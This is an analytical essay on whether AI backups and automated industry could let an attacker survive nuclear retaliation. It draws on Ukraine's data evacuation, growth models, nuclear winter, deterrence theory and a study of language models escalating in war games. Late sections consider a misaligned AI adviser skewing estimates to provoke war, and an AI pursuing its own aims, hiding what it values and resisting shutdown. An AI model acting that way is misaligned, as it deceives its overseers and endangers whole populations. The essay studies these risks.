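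Estonia already stores government data abroad, but it is still working towards running a government with it. *L'Estonia ha un piano digitale per difendersi dalla Russia* (Cerulus and O'Regan, 2026) describes a programme to keep all essential services online from Luxembourg and other European sites if Estonia's data centres are destroyed or the country is occupied. Allan Allmere, an adviser at the justice ministry, told Cerulus and O'Regan that the data must also remain readable decades from now. Seven years after the first databases reached Luxembourg, Estonia, one of the world's most digitised states, is still moving its systems. It has not had to govern from there, so its experience is evidence about preparation more than recovery.

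Ukraine had to copy government data out of the country during a war, because its law required certain data to stay there until parliament changed it a week before the 2022 invasion. Amazon's *Safeguarding Ukraine's data to preserve its present and build its future* reports that company staff met Ukrainian officials on the day Russia invaded, and that rugged storage devices had arrived in Ukraine by that Sunday. The devices were the size of a suitcase (Los Angeles Times, *Out of a war zone and into the cloud*, 2022). Each could hold up to 80 terabytes (Nextgov, *Ukraine Tech Chief*, 2022), enough for about 50 copies of the AI model Kimi K3.

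Within four months Ukraine had moved more than 10 petabytes (10,000 terabytes) of data from 42 government authorities, 24 universities and dozens of companies. PrivatBank, which served 40% of the population, moved 270 applications and 4 petabytes of customer data off 3,500 servers in under 45 days. Its customers could still reach their money, and displaced students could prove what degrees they held. Ukraine's digital minister said Amazon's help had "saved the Ukrainian government and economy", though he was speaking at an Amazon conference.

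Ukraine copied most of the data while the original servers were still running, so it was rescuing data more than restoring it. The officials, bank staff and engineers who knew how the systems worked were still alive, and the foreign data centres were undamaged.

A cyberattack on 19 December 2024 came closer to testing recovery. Russian hackers disabled registers belonging to the Ukrainian justice ministry, which manages about 60 state databases. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine recovers key notarial registers affected by Russian cyberattack* (2024) reports that the hackers also claimed to have destroyed the backups in Poland. If they had, and if no other copies existed, the data would have been lost despite being stored abroad. But the justice minister later said that all the data had survived, according to Ukrinform's *State registers fully restored following cyberattack, Ukrainian data remain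 intact*.

Even so, recovery took about a month. Notaries could register wills and powers of attorney again by 30 December, but the last critical registers came back only on 20 January. Most property deals stopped in the meantime, because nobody could legally buy or sell real estate without the register, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Ukraine*. Staff then had to add the records that had piled up during the outage, according to The Record's *Ukraine restores state registers after suspected Russian cyberattack*. The attack had not killed any staff or destroyed their offices, so the same job would presumably take much longer after a nuclear strike.

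### Where copying stops

Copying works on information, and most of what a country would lose in a nuclear attack is only partly information.

| What the attack destroys | What a backup can bring back | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| An AI data centre | Weights, software, settings | Chips, power, cooling, fast networks |
| A factory | Designs, machine settings, supplier lists | Machines, materials, the building |
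| A workforce | Skills that a model has learned or somebody has written down | The people |
| A town | Maps and records of who owned what | The homes and their residents |
| A government | Laws, accounts, registers | Officials, and the public's willingness to obey |

AI has made the biggest difference to whether skills can be restored from a backup. A state could always store blueprints and textbooks, but people had to spend years learning to use them. A restored model can write software or check a design as soon as it is running, and every new set of chips can run another copy. This is the best reason to think AI would make recovery easier than it was for earlier societies.

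But a model can only learn from what somebody recorded. In the 2000s the United States had trouble making Fogbank, a classified material for one of its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and nearly all the staff who had made it in the 1980s had left. When engineers got the process going again, the product still wasn't right. They eventually found that it needed an impurity that had been in the original ingredients but that modern purification removed. The original makers had not known that the impurity mattered, so no backup of their knowledge would have included it. An AI system might rediscover such things by experiment, but it would need a laboratory and materials.

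A backup can store chip designs, but not the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those machines all come from one Dutch company, ASML, and each has more than 100,000 parts. How quickly a damaged country could replace them would depend on industrial capacity, and better backups would help only with the instructions.

Human lives are the main irreplaceable loss, regardless of how much leaders value them. Finnveden and colleagues discuss whole-brain emulation, a hypothetical technology that would copy human minds into software, but they expect artificial general intelligence to come first. Until emulation exists, a backup can restore records of the people killed, such as a population register, but not the people themselves.

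Political authority also depends on living people accepting it. Cerulus and O'Regan compare Estonia's plan to Charles de Gaulle running Free France from London with access to the cloud. But de Gaulle's difficulty was getting others to accept him as France's leader, and the United States did not formally recognise his provisional government until October 1944. A surviving official with the right keys might control the treasury's accounts, but soldiers and police would still have to decide whether to follow orders.

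If a government relied on AI, two sites could restore the same system from backups made on different dates. Both would have valid keys, and both could issue orders. Engineers usually prevent this by allowing a site to act only while it is in contact with a majority of all the sites, which means at least 51 in a network of 100. If an attack destroyed 99, the rule would stop the last one from acting. The designers could drop the rule, but then a site that had merely lost its connection, even in peacetime, might take command as if it were the only survivor.

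## How fast the surviving part could rebuild

The forum commenter thought that the surviving 1% of a country could rebuild the rest. How long that would take depends on how much survived and how quickly the remnant could grow. If it grows at a steady rate,

recovery time = doubling time × log₂(1 / surviving fraction).

The logarithm is the number of times the surviving economy must double to regain its old size. A country that keeps half its economy needs one doubling, and one that keeps 1% needs 6.6. The world economy produced twice as much in 2019 as in 2000, according to Open Philanthropy, so 20 years is a reasonable doubling time for ordinary growth. At that pace, the country that keeps 1% would take about 133 years to recover. If its economy could double every year, it would take less than seven.

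| Share surviving | Doublings needed | Doubling every 20 years | Every 8 years | Every 20 months | Every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 20 years | 8 years | 1.7 years | 1 year |
| 10% | 3.3 | 66 years | 27 years | 5.5 years | 3.3 years |
| 1% | 6.6 | 133 years | 53 years | 11 years | 6.6 years |
| 0.1% | 10 | 199 years | 80 years | 17 years | 10 years |

The eight-year column is close to Japan's growth in the 1950s and 1960s, one of the fastest long booms on record. Even at that rate, a country reduced to 1% would need half a century to recover. The last two columns apply only to an economy that needs no human workers, which nobody has built.

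Fast growth would also make heavier retaliation less effective. Halving the surviving part again would delay an ordinary economy's recovery by another 20 years, but would delay the recovery of an economy that doubled annually by only one year.

### Where a one-year doubling time comes from

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that a fully automated American economy could double its physical output about once a year. Binder argues that a country today gains little from building a second set of factories because it has no spare workers to run them, so it consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and spends most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment. If AI could do the thinking and robots the manual work, factories could produce their own workers, and the country could put nearly all its output into more factories and robots.

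Binder calculates the speed from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and from figures on how much equipment each one holds. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* explains the method, which goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. Suppose there were only one industry, in which every $100 of equipment yields $90 of goods a year after paying for materials, and $10 of equipment wears out. That leaves $80 for more equipment, so the stock grows at 80% a year. Because the new machines start producing at once, it doubles in a little over ten months. With hundreds of industries, the method finds the mix that can expand fastest without any industry running short of what another supplies. For the United States, with factories running at the pace they could sustain in a national emergency, the maximum growth rate is about 79% a year.

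Less favourable assumptions slow this down, but not by much. With construction delays, the doubling time is still well under two years. If people consume half the output, it is 20 months. If solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants replace fossil fuels, it is closer to two years than one. If robots cost ten times as much and AI needs ten times as much computing, it is just over two years at today's working hours. According to the post, these results are in line with other estimates that assume full automation, including one by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought.

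But these growth rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Binder expects today's economy to take several years to double the first time, because it has few autonomous robots and not enough of the machine tools that make them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. A remnant that followed the same path and then doubled every year would take between ten and eleven years to grow back from 1%. Even this estimate assumes that AI can do all the work from the day the war ends.

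Robots are much further from that point than software is. Binder notes that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. But *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that most cannot do much useful work. Manufacturers also made about 570,000 robotic arms, but engineers have traditionally had to program every motion of such arms in advance.

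Denain and Rivière asked how quickly production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual jobs. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that convert a motor's fast spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Existing suppliers make enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think that if demand took off at the end of 2027, the world could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. These figures assume intact suppliers around the world and human engineers to run the factories. During the Second World War, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, with massive government funding and no attacks on its plants.

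After a war in the next few years, people would do most of the rebuilding, so the table's one-year column would not apply. It could apply later to a country that had automated its industry before the war.

### What the remnant would have to contain

The formula assumes that an economy can shrink to 1% of its size and keep the same proportions. Input-output tables make the same assumption, since they allow an economy to run 1% of a chip factory. But industries come in whole plants, and an industry with few plants can easily vanish altogether. Suppose every plant in a country has an independent 1% chance of surviving. An industry with 500 plants has a 99% chance of keeping at least one, while an industry with five plants has a 95% chance of losing them all. If the country can't do without that industry, its growth will stall until it rebuilds a plant or buys the product abroad, however much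 of everything else survived.

Advanced chips are the clearest case. Three companies make nearly all the most advanced processors, and all three depend on lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML. ASML gets its mirrors from one German supplier, Zeiss. An American or Chinese remnant would depend on factories in Europe even if every chip plant at home had survived.

One reader of Binder's post thought that doubling advanced chip production every year could turn out to be the main obstacle to growth, even in peacetime. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, so it could spend much more on them without slowing down much, but conceded that the tables might hide a problem inside a larger sector. This reply is much weaker after a nuclear war, because extra spending can't buy machines that nobody makes any more. Another reader suggested that older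 kinds of chip would be easier to produce in quantity because they do not need the most advanced lithography. A remnant might have to settle for those and use more electricity for the same work.

The surviving part might not need new chips at first. By the post's central estimate, one server with eight AI chips could do the thinking of more than a hundred workers, so 100,000 surviving chips could do the thinking of over a million. The estimate is very uncertain because plausible figures for the computing power that matches a human brain span a factor of 10,000. But if the central estimate is roughly right, the surviving part would run short of robots and machinery long before it ran short of artificial engineers.

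The surviving chips would also wear out. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips in 2024, faults in the chips and their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. If every fault had ruined a chip, about 9% of the chips would have failed within a year and half within a little over seven years. Many of the faults were probably temporary, but a damaged country would have worse power, worse cooling and fewer spare parts than Meta did. At that rate of loss, an economy that doubled every 20 years would lose most of its chips before it doubled once. One that doubled every year would have a much better chance of making replacements in time.

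Electricity has to come back before almost anything else can. Most large power stations need outside power to start, so engineers have to restart the grid in stages, beginning with a few hydroelectric or diesel plants that can start without it. Many of the mines and pipelines that supply fuel also need electricity.

Mining looks like less of a problem. Binder estimates that it makes up about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would barely slow growth. Mines are also scattered and remote, and a ruined country would have plenty of scrap steel and copper. Oil is the exception, because the cheap reserves would run out once an automated economy had grown severalfold. An economy rebuilding from 1% of its prewar size would not reach that limit for many doublings, but it would still need working refineries.

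Transport could be a bigger obstacle, since a steelworks cannot run if the railway that brings its ore has lost its bridges. *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, a 2026 paper by Nick Ritchie for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, warns that modern food, energy and trade systems favour efficiency over resilience. Failures could therefore spread far beyond the blast zones, and much of the 1% that escaped the warheads might be unable to operate alone.

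### Recovery after 1945, and what Cold War planners left out

Countries have recovered from war much faster than a 20-year doubling time would suggest. West German industry produced about 40% of its 1936 output in 1947 and more than 110% in 1950, doubling roughly every two years. Hiroshima's trams ran again three days after the atomic bomb, and the city regained its prewar population in the late 1950s. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) found that the typical bombed Japanese city returned to its former size relative to other cities within about 15 years.

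Much of this recovery involved restarting industry more than rebuilding it. Germany had invested so heavily during the war that its industry had more equipment in 1945 than in 1936, despite the bombing, but it was short of coal, working railways and sound money. Some losses in a nuclear war would also be shortages that idled intact equipment, and data centres that lacked only electricity could come back quickly. But a country that had lost 99% of its industry would have very little to restart. West Germany and Japan also received American aid, and Hiroshima could draw on the rest of Japan.

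Both countries had also kept most of their skilled people, which probably mattered more than the buildings. Fabian Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compared how Nazi dismissals of scientists and Allied bombing of facilities affected German and Austrian science departments. In the short run, losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output about four times as much as losing 10% of its facilities. The bombed departments caught up after the war, while those that had lost scientists were still behind decades later. University research is very different from steelmaking, and stored AI models could replace some of the lost expertise. Still, the recoveries after 1945 are evidence about countries that lost buildings but kept most of their experts, whereas a nuclear attack on cities would destroy both.

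*The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, summarizes secret government calculations of a Soviet first strike followed by American retaliation against military and economic targets. In these calculations, the retaliation damages 70 to 90% of the manufacturing it targets. It kills 20 to 40% of the Soviet population if people stay where they are, or 9 to 14% if they have left the cities. By the recovery formula, the targeted industries would need 1.7 to 3.3 doublings to recover.

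However, the planners had chosen the 70 to 90% in advance as a goal for the attack, so the figure is weak evidence of how much industry would survive. They also counted only direct damage. According to the summary, recovery and postwar power had "not even been properly formulated for analysis".

According to the study, the survivors would also have to raise production enough to cover consumption and wear before their stocks ran out. This is a second threshold, and a remnant could fail to reach it even if it had one of every kind of factory. If 1% of industry and half the population survive, output per person is 2% of what it was, which is less than the survivors need to stay alive. With nothing left to reinvest, the economy shrinks, and the recovery formula no longer applies. An AI that kept its output for itself could reinvest far more, but only if it had the robots to do the survivors'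 work.

Rowen (1960), in *National Security and the American Economy in the 1960's*, told Congress that "mobilization after nuclear attack can be ruled out", because survival would take up everyone's effort. He also warned that a retaliatory strike might arrive so weakened that the attacker could "recover rapidly". The two statements concern attacks of very different sizes. The second is close to the modern resilience argument, but Rowen worried that too little retaliation would get through, while the forum commenter worried that it would have little effect.

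### Soot and reduced sunlight

Smoke from burning cities could slow recovery worldwide by causing a nuclear winter. Soot that rises above the rain clouds can stay in the air for years, blocking sunlight. According to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), scientists largely agree that a lot of soot at that height would cool the whole planet, but they disagree about how much would get there. University and civilian government scientists have generally expected severe cooling after a major war, while scientists at the US nuclear weapons laboratories have generally doubted it.

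The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) did not settle the dispute. The committee ran no models of its own and found large unknowns at nearly every step, from how much of a modern city would burn to how much soot rain would wash out. Because many older studies had assumed tens of thousands of warheads, it proposed that future studies model wars of 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads, and a single explosion. A United Nations panel should report in 2027. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) describes the panel's work as still under way in November.

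*The Impact of Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios on Renewable Energy Production* (Varne, Blouin and colleagues, 2024) estimates power output in a severe case, using a climate simulation of a war between NATO and Russia that puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. In the first full year afterwards, solar farms north of the tropics produce between nothing and 20% of their normal output, and solar farms in the tropics produce about 45%. Wind farms in the north produce around 65%. In a world that ran entirely on renewable energy, combined wind and solar output would fall by 59% and take more than a decade to recover fully.

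The present economy would lose only about 4% of its energy, because it gets so little from wind and sun. An automated economy that had given up fossil fuels could be in much more trouble. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* explains that an economy running on solar panels can grow only as fast as the panels generate the energy used to make them. If a panel takes one year to do this, the economy cannot double in less than about eight months. If soot cuts the panel's output to a tenth, it takes ten years, and the shortest possible doubling time rises to about seven years. A state could avoid the worst of this by building nuclear, geothermal and hydroelectric plants beforehand.

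A nuclear war would harm people more than the power supply. Varne and colleagues cite an estimate that crop production could fall by as much as 89%. One substitute is protein from microbes that feed on natural gas, but making enough for everyone would take about 31% of the world's energy, leaving less for rebuilding. The atmospheric scientist Brian Toon estimates that explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people. In the announcement of his lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), he adds that environmental change and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of extra skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia.

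An attacker could bring much of this on itself. In the 1980s the astronomer Carl Sagan argued that the climate could threaten a country's survival even if it won a nuclear war with little damage at home, an idea that Ross says scientists now call "self-assured destruction". It adds a loss to the simple model of deterrence that does not depend on any retaliation. If *W* is the harm from the attacker's own soot, the attacker has reason to hold back when

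*p* × *H* + *W* > *G*.

*W* might be small for a strike on silos in open country, because there is much less to burn. It would be far larger for a strike on cities, which would be needed to prevent the enemy's recovery. The resilience argument therefore depends on the kind of first strike that would block the most sunlight over the attacker's own territory.

### Rebuilding while other countries grow

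Even if the surviving part of the attacker rebuilds, an unharmed neutral country may keep its lead. Suppose the two countries were the same size before the war and the attacker fell to 1% of that, leaving the neutral country 100 times as large. If both then double every year, the attacker regains its old size after 6.6 years, but by then the neutral country has also grown a hundredfold. Rebuilding alone would not give the attacker a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals.

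To close the gap, the attacker would have to grow faster than the neutral country. If their doubling times are *A* and *N* years,

catch-up time = log₂(100) / (1/*A* − 1/*N*).

An attacker that doubled its output every year would overtake a neutral country growing at an ordinary rate, doubling every 20 years, in about seven years. If the neutral country had also automated and was doubling its output every 20 months, the attacker would take nearly 17 years to catch up.

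The seven-year case is the best one for the resilience argument. It isn't absurd, since a state might start a war because it was far ahead in automation, and a real neutral country would suffer from soot and lost trade. But the attacker would spend most of those seven years much weaker than a neutral country that had just watched it start a nuclear war. That country could use force to stop the recovery, or automate its own industry. Binder thinks some country always would, because the profits and military advantage are so large.

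If the attacker had lost its chip plants or the machines to equip them, a neutral country could refuse to sell it replacements, or sell them only in return for disarmament.

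## Whose losses deter

A threat of retaliation works on whoever decides to attack, so its strength depends on what that person cares about. A leader who cares mainly about the country's inhabitants will be little reassured by a plan to rebuild its factories. The resilience argument therefore depends on the leader caring mainly about factories or other things survivors could rebuild.

### Hostages and unacceptable damage

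The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, distinguishes brute force from the power to hurt. A tank that pushes through a roadblock uses brute force, which works regardless of what the people behind the roadblock want. The power to hurt depends on what the other side wants, because it is meant to change their decision. Schelling points out that a hundred million Soviet deaths would have been useless for stopping a Soviet attack, especially if they came afterwards. The prospect of those deaths could help only if Soviet leaders expected them beforehand. He calls hostages the power to hurt in its purest form, and the threat of a second strike in effect holds the attacker's country hostage.

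Hostages are useless if the other side doesn't care about them. Schelling therefore thinks a state has to know what its adversary treasures and fears. The adversary also has to believe that it can avoid the harm by holding back. The two sides' interests can't be completely opposed, or there would be no outcome that both preferred to hurting each other.

Deterrence also depends on who in a country makes the decision. German bombs frightened Londoners in 1940, but in Schelling's account they affected Churchill's government mainly by making the country less efficient, because they disrupted transport and made people late for work. An AI that ran a country might regard the loss of its cities in much the same way.

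In *Deterrence and Perception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis gives examples of governments that misjudged what their opponents valued. He thinks that threatening to destroy Cambodia's cities could not have coerced Pol Pot, whose Khmer Rouge had emptied them. In the 1960s, American officials thought that heavy bombing could make North Vietnam give up because, as Walt Rostow put it, Ho Chi Minh had "an industrial complex to protect". But North Vietnam valued reunification more and kept fighting through almost unprecedented punishment, even though it had no AI to help rebuild its factories. Jervis suspects, however, that deterrence fails more often because one side doubts that the other will carry out its threat.

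Planners have often treated the "unacceptable damage" that a second strike must threaten as a fixed quantity. A 1964 U.S. Naval Institute article objected that the judgment was complex and subjective, since it depended on how much importance someone gave to power, human life and peace. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for most of the 1960s, eventually set the level at a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. His staff chose those figures partly because additional warheads would have done little further damage, so they are weak evidence of what Soviet leaders feared. At that level of damage, a country that used AI to restore its industry would still have lost up to a quarter of its people.

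### An elected government

If retaliation killed 1% of Americans, about 3.4 million people would die, more than eight times the country's military deaths in the Second World War. The politicians who ordered the first strike might be among the dead. If they lived, they would have to govern survivors who knew their leaders had started the war.

Democracies sometimes give up after much smaller losses. Gartzke (2019) notes in *Blood and robots* that the deaths of 18 Americans in Mogadishu persuaded President Clinton to withdraw from Somalia. Gartzke expects drones and other machines that replace soldiers to make civilians more tempting targets, because an enemy that sees destroyed machines replaced will look for people to kill instead. By the same reasoning, a nuclear retaliator whose enemy had well-protected backups would have more reason to aim at cities. But the stakes in Somalia were low,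 and the United States has accepted enormous casualties in wars it thought were worth fighting.

A government might try to save its people as well as its AI. In the 1979 calculations of a nuclear war, evacuating Soviet cities cut deaths by more than half. But evacuation takes days and would be visible from space, so the other side would have time to disperse its weapons. Even the lowest of those estimates, 9% of the population, would mean about 30 million dead Americans today.

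The 80,000 Hours interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* covers the late 1940s, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons and did not use them against the Soviet Union. This restraint was partly practical, because the American arsenal was small and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe. Still, it is some evidence that an elected government may decline to attack even when nuclear retaliation is impossible.

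For such a government, AI resilience would remove the economic part of the expected loss but leave most of the human part. That might make the government somewhat bolder in a crisis, but it would still be far from willing to accept 99% destruction.

### A ruler who wants to stay in power

Some rulers would mind losing their police more than their citizens. Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, argued that Soviet leaders valued the regime's military, industrial and political power as well as the lives and prosperity of the people. Jervis explains that a threat based on this view required the United States to target the army, the internal security forces and the Communist Party. By the 1980s, the defence secretary Caspar Weinberger was saying that US strategy consciously did not target the population, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2023), an American think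 tank. In another paper, the institute (2023) defends this approach, arguing that a lesser threat might leave the losses from aggression tolerable.

Jervis raised a similar objection to threatening the Soviet regime, decades before anyone made the resilience argument about AI. If Soviet leaders believed their own claims of popular support, they might have expected the party to regenerate after a war. American leaders did not think losing the machinery of government would end democracy permanently, and Soviet leaders might have had similar faith in their own system. Jervis also doubted that threatening the regime was any more credible than threatening cities, because the Soviet Union would have had the same reason to hit American cities in return.

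AI could make regeneration more realistic. A ruler today depends on many officers, censors and informers, any of whom might desert or refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI systems and robots did their work, the ruler could restore part of the security apparatus from backups after a retaliatory strike, as long as enough hardware survived. There would also be fewer people able to refuse an order for a first strike. The resilience argument applies better to this ruler than to any other human decision-maker.

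But retaliation could still kill the ruler, who has no backup. Even if he survived in a bunker, he might emerge to find that the officer who held the encryption keys had taken over. A nuclear war would also risk the power he already has, which is what he most wants to keep. A ruler who expects to lose everything anyway in a coup or an invasion, however, has much less reason to fear retaliation, with or without AI.

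### A smaller lead, and less reason to protect civilians

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* answers the original resilience argument by asking how large a technological or military lead different actors would need before they attacked. Actors that care mainly about the future, recover easily or tolerate a lot of risk would strike with a smaller lead. A state that cared about its civilians would need to be so far ahead that it could win with almost no losses. In the paper's example, a democratic United States would not try to overpower China with AI-enabled superweapons unless it was practically certain of avoiding a catastrophic response. An authoritarian country would have fewer qualms, and a misaligned AI, one whose aims conflict with its developers' aims, would have even fewer.

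The simple model of deterrence gives the same result. In the earlier example, cutting the loss from 1,000 to 50 lets an attacker strike when it is 80% sure of avoiding retaliation, instead of 99%. A country might become 80% sure years before it became 99% sure, because the last few submarines are the hardest to find.

The author also thinks that governments protect people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines did all that work and leaders themselves were safe, leaders would find it easier to trade civilians' safety for strategic gain. The author describes this as the military version of gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could slowly lose influence as institutions stopped needing their labour.

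The author expects this to encourage brinkmanship more than deliberate nuclear war. In brinkmanship, each side lets the risk of war rise, hoping the other will give way first. Suppose a leader will accept risk until the expected loss equals the value of the prize. For a prize worth 10, the leader would accept a 1% risk of war if the loss would be 1,000, but a 5% risk if it would be 200. Over ten such crises, the chance of at least one war is about 10% in the first case and 40% in the second, even if the leader never wants one. The author imagines such a war starting by accident over an American demand for more of the Moon's surface.

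I would be surprised if leaders' concern for civilians turned out to depend mainly on needing their labour.

 

Most people care about their children, friends and country for reasons unrelated to economic output, and governments already spend heavily on retired people who neither work nor fight. Gartzke thinks that human life counts for more in advanced societies, partly because labour there is scarce. Full automation would end that scarcity.

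Elected leaders would also still need votes after they stopped needing workers. That need protects civilians only while elections can still remove a government, and Gartzke warns that military machines may free leaders from the need to win public support before they use force. The scenario is also weak on the leaders' own safety, because they would have to protect themselves and their families from blast and fallout and then spend the rest of their lives in a ruined country. These replies are strong for a working democracy but much weaker for a ruler with an automated army.

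### A government that takes advice from AI

When people make the final decision, retaliation threatens the same things as before, but AI advice can change how likely or how harmful they expect it to be. Suppose a planning system predicts that the country would recover 90% of its expected losses within a few years, and the leaders count only the rest. The loss they count falls from 1,000 to 100, so the chance of retaliation needed to deter them rises from 1% to 10%. The prediction may be wrong, because it would depend on guesses about chip supplies, power grids and soot that nobody can test before a war.

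An AI system can have this effect without being connected to the launch controls. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that language models used for mission analysis can amplify other inputs that shape nuclear decisions. Requiring human approval may not help much. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, keeping a human in the loop does not appear to cure automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. People who share a task with a machine may also put in less effort, as they often do with human colleagues.

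Good advice could also make leaders more cautious. American planners in the 1970s counted only direct damage, so a more thorough analysis would probably have raised their estimate of losses. An AI adviser might notice that recovery depended on a single foreign supplier, or describe in detail what would happen to the wounded.

An adviser with aims of its own would be far more dangerous. It could skew its estimates to bring about a war that the leaders would otherwise have rejected. They would still give the order, but the threat to their cities would not have deterred the adviser that persuaded them.

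### An AI acting on its own aims

Schelling writes that the threat of pure damage "will not work against an unmanned vehicle". He is discussing drivers competing for space on the road, where a threat works only if the other driver values his car or his limbs. A simple automatic launch system is like the unmanned vehicle because it has no stake in what happens next. But Schelling requires only that the victim can feel pain or has something to lose, and an AI with aims can lose the chance to achieve them, whether or not it feels anything.

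Copies would make many ordinary threats ineffective. If an AI regarded a restored copy as itself, or valued its own survival only as a means to its aims, destroying one data centre would deprive it only of some time, some equipment and whatever it had learned since the last backup. Retaliation against cities would kill millions of people, but the threat of it would not deter an AI that placed no value on them.

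Suppose the AI cares equally about every year of a million-year future. A ten-year delay would reduce that future's value by one hundred-thousandth, while a 1% chance of permanent defeat would reduce its expected value by 1%, a thousand times as much. The forum post groups actors that care about the future with those that tolerate risk, but this AI would accept huge temporary damage and still avoid a small risk of losing for good. If it expected a 70% chance of success by waiting and 60% by fighting, it would wait, even if it could rebuild everything the war destroyed.

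To deter such an AI, a state would have to threaten its chances of ever recovering. It might aim at chip factories and stored copies, or arrange for countries outside the war to hunt down whatever was left. Involving other countries could be especially useful, because the AI could not escape the threat by destroying one enemy. The commenter's AI avoids this problem only because the example leaves no one to oppose it.

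Other aims would make an AI easier to threaten. An AI that wanted to finish a project soon would want to avoid a strike that delayed it, and one that cared about human welfare would count a destroyed city as a loss in itself. Because training shapes an AI's aims, it might affect deterrence as much as the number of backups does.

A threat against an AI might still fail on Schelling's other conditions. Developers cannot yet read a model's aims reliably, so a state might not know what to threaten. The AI would also have a reason to pretend not to care about losses, since this would make threats look pointless. And it would have to believe that restraint would be rewarded. If it expected people to shut it down or retrain it whatever it did, it would gain nothing by holding back. Schelling makes the same point about certain death, which may stun a person but "gives him no choice". An AI that wanted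 the entire future for itself would have little to bargain over, though it might still prefer a safe share to a risky attempt at the whole.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, 21 in total. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Once a player reached the nuclear options, the simulation had a 5 to 15% chance of replacing its choice with a more severe one. Twelve games had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns,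 and the other nine could last up to 40.

Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and none chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Payne's appendix counts 28 cases in which a model used nuclear weapons and the opponent had another turn to respond. The opponent de-escalated in four of them (14%), although the main text gives 18% for the same threshold.

The rules of the game explain a lot about these results, which may not mean that AI systems are unafraid of nuclear retaliation. Players won by gaining territory, and whoever chose the more escalatory action generally gained it, so backing down usually meant losing territory. Nuclear combat wore down each side's forces, but civilian deaths did not affect the score, so a model was not penalized for ignoring its population and could not show concern for it by winning.

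The 28 cases from the games show only whether nuclear use made an opponent back down during a war, whereas a second strike is supposed to prevent the first attack. All-out nuclear war occurred only three times, and in two of those the simulation had escalated a lesser choice by GPT-5.2. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war, after being told in the scenario's instructions that the side that struck first would "likely survive and dominate".

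The games did not let a country restore its AI from backup or rebuild its industry. The models played human leaders with written biographies, so their choices may reflect what they had learned about Cold War politicians more than any aims of their own. The sample is also small, as Payne acknowledges. Even if the 28 cases were independent, the true rate of de-escalation could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 31%, and several cases came from the same games. All three companies have since released newer models.

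The games are more informative about how hard it is to tell what an AI system will risk. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and rarely used nuclear weapons in them. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won six out of eight. Its behaviour in the open-ended games was therefore a very poor guide to what it would do when time was running out. Gemini threatened to launch at population centres, while GPT-5.2 described its strikes as avoiding them, although the rules did not reward this.

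## The Cold War precedent

In the 1970s, some American analysts made an argument about the Soviet Union much like the one about AI. The Soviet government was building shelters, planning to evacuate its cities in a crisis and, they believed, spreading out its factories. They argued that if the country could survive American retaliation and rebuild quickly, its leaders would have less reason to fear a nuclear war. US intelligence agencies investigated the claim, American planners changed their targets partly because of it, and many of the papers are now public.

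### The fear of Soviet civil defence

*The role of civil defense in Soviet strategy* (Goure, 1963) described a Soviet military that thought a nuclear war might drag on. Civil defence was meant to keep the country running while it tried to win nuclear superiority during the war. By the time *War Survival in Soviet Strategy* (Goure, 1976) came out, Soviet civil defence had gone from an obscure subject to what a reviewer called a "cause celebre" for some people.

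In November 1976, Thomas K. Jones, a Boeing manager who had spent three years on the American delegation to the SALT arms control talks, told a U.S. congressional committee that Soviet industry could recover from full American retaliation in two to four years. The United States, he said, would need about twelve years to recover from a nuclear attack. He estimated that if the Soviet Union evacuated its cities first, about 98% of its people would survive, even if the United States targeted the areas they had moved to.

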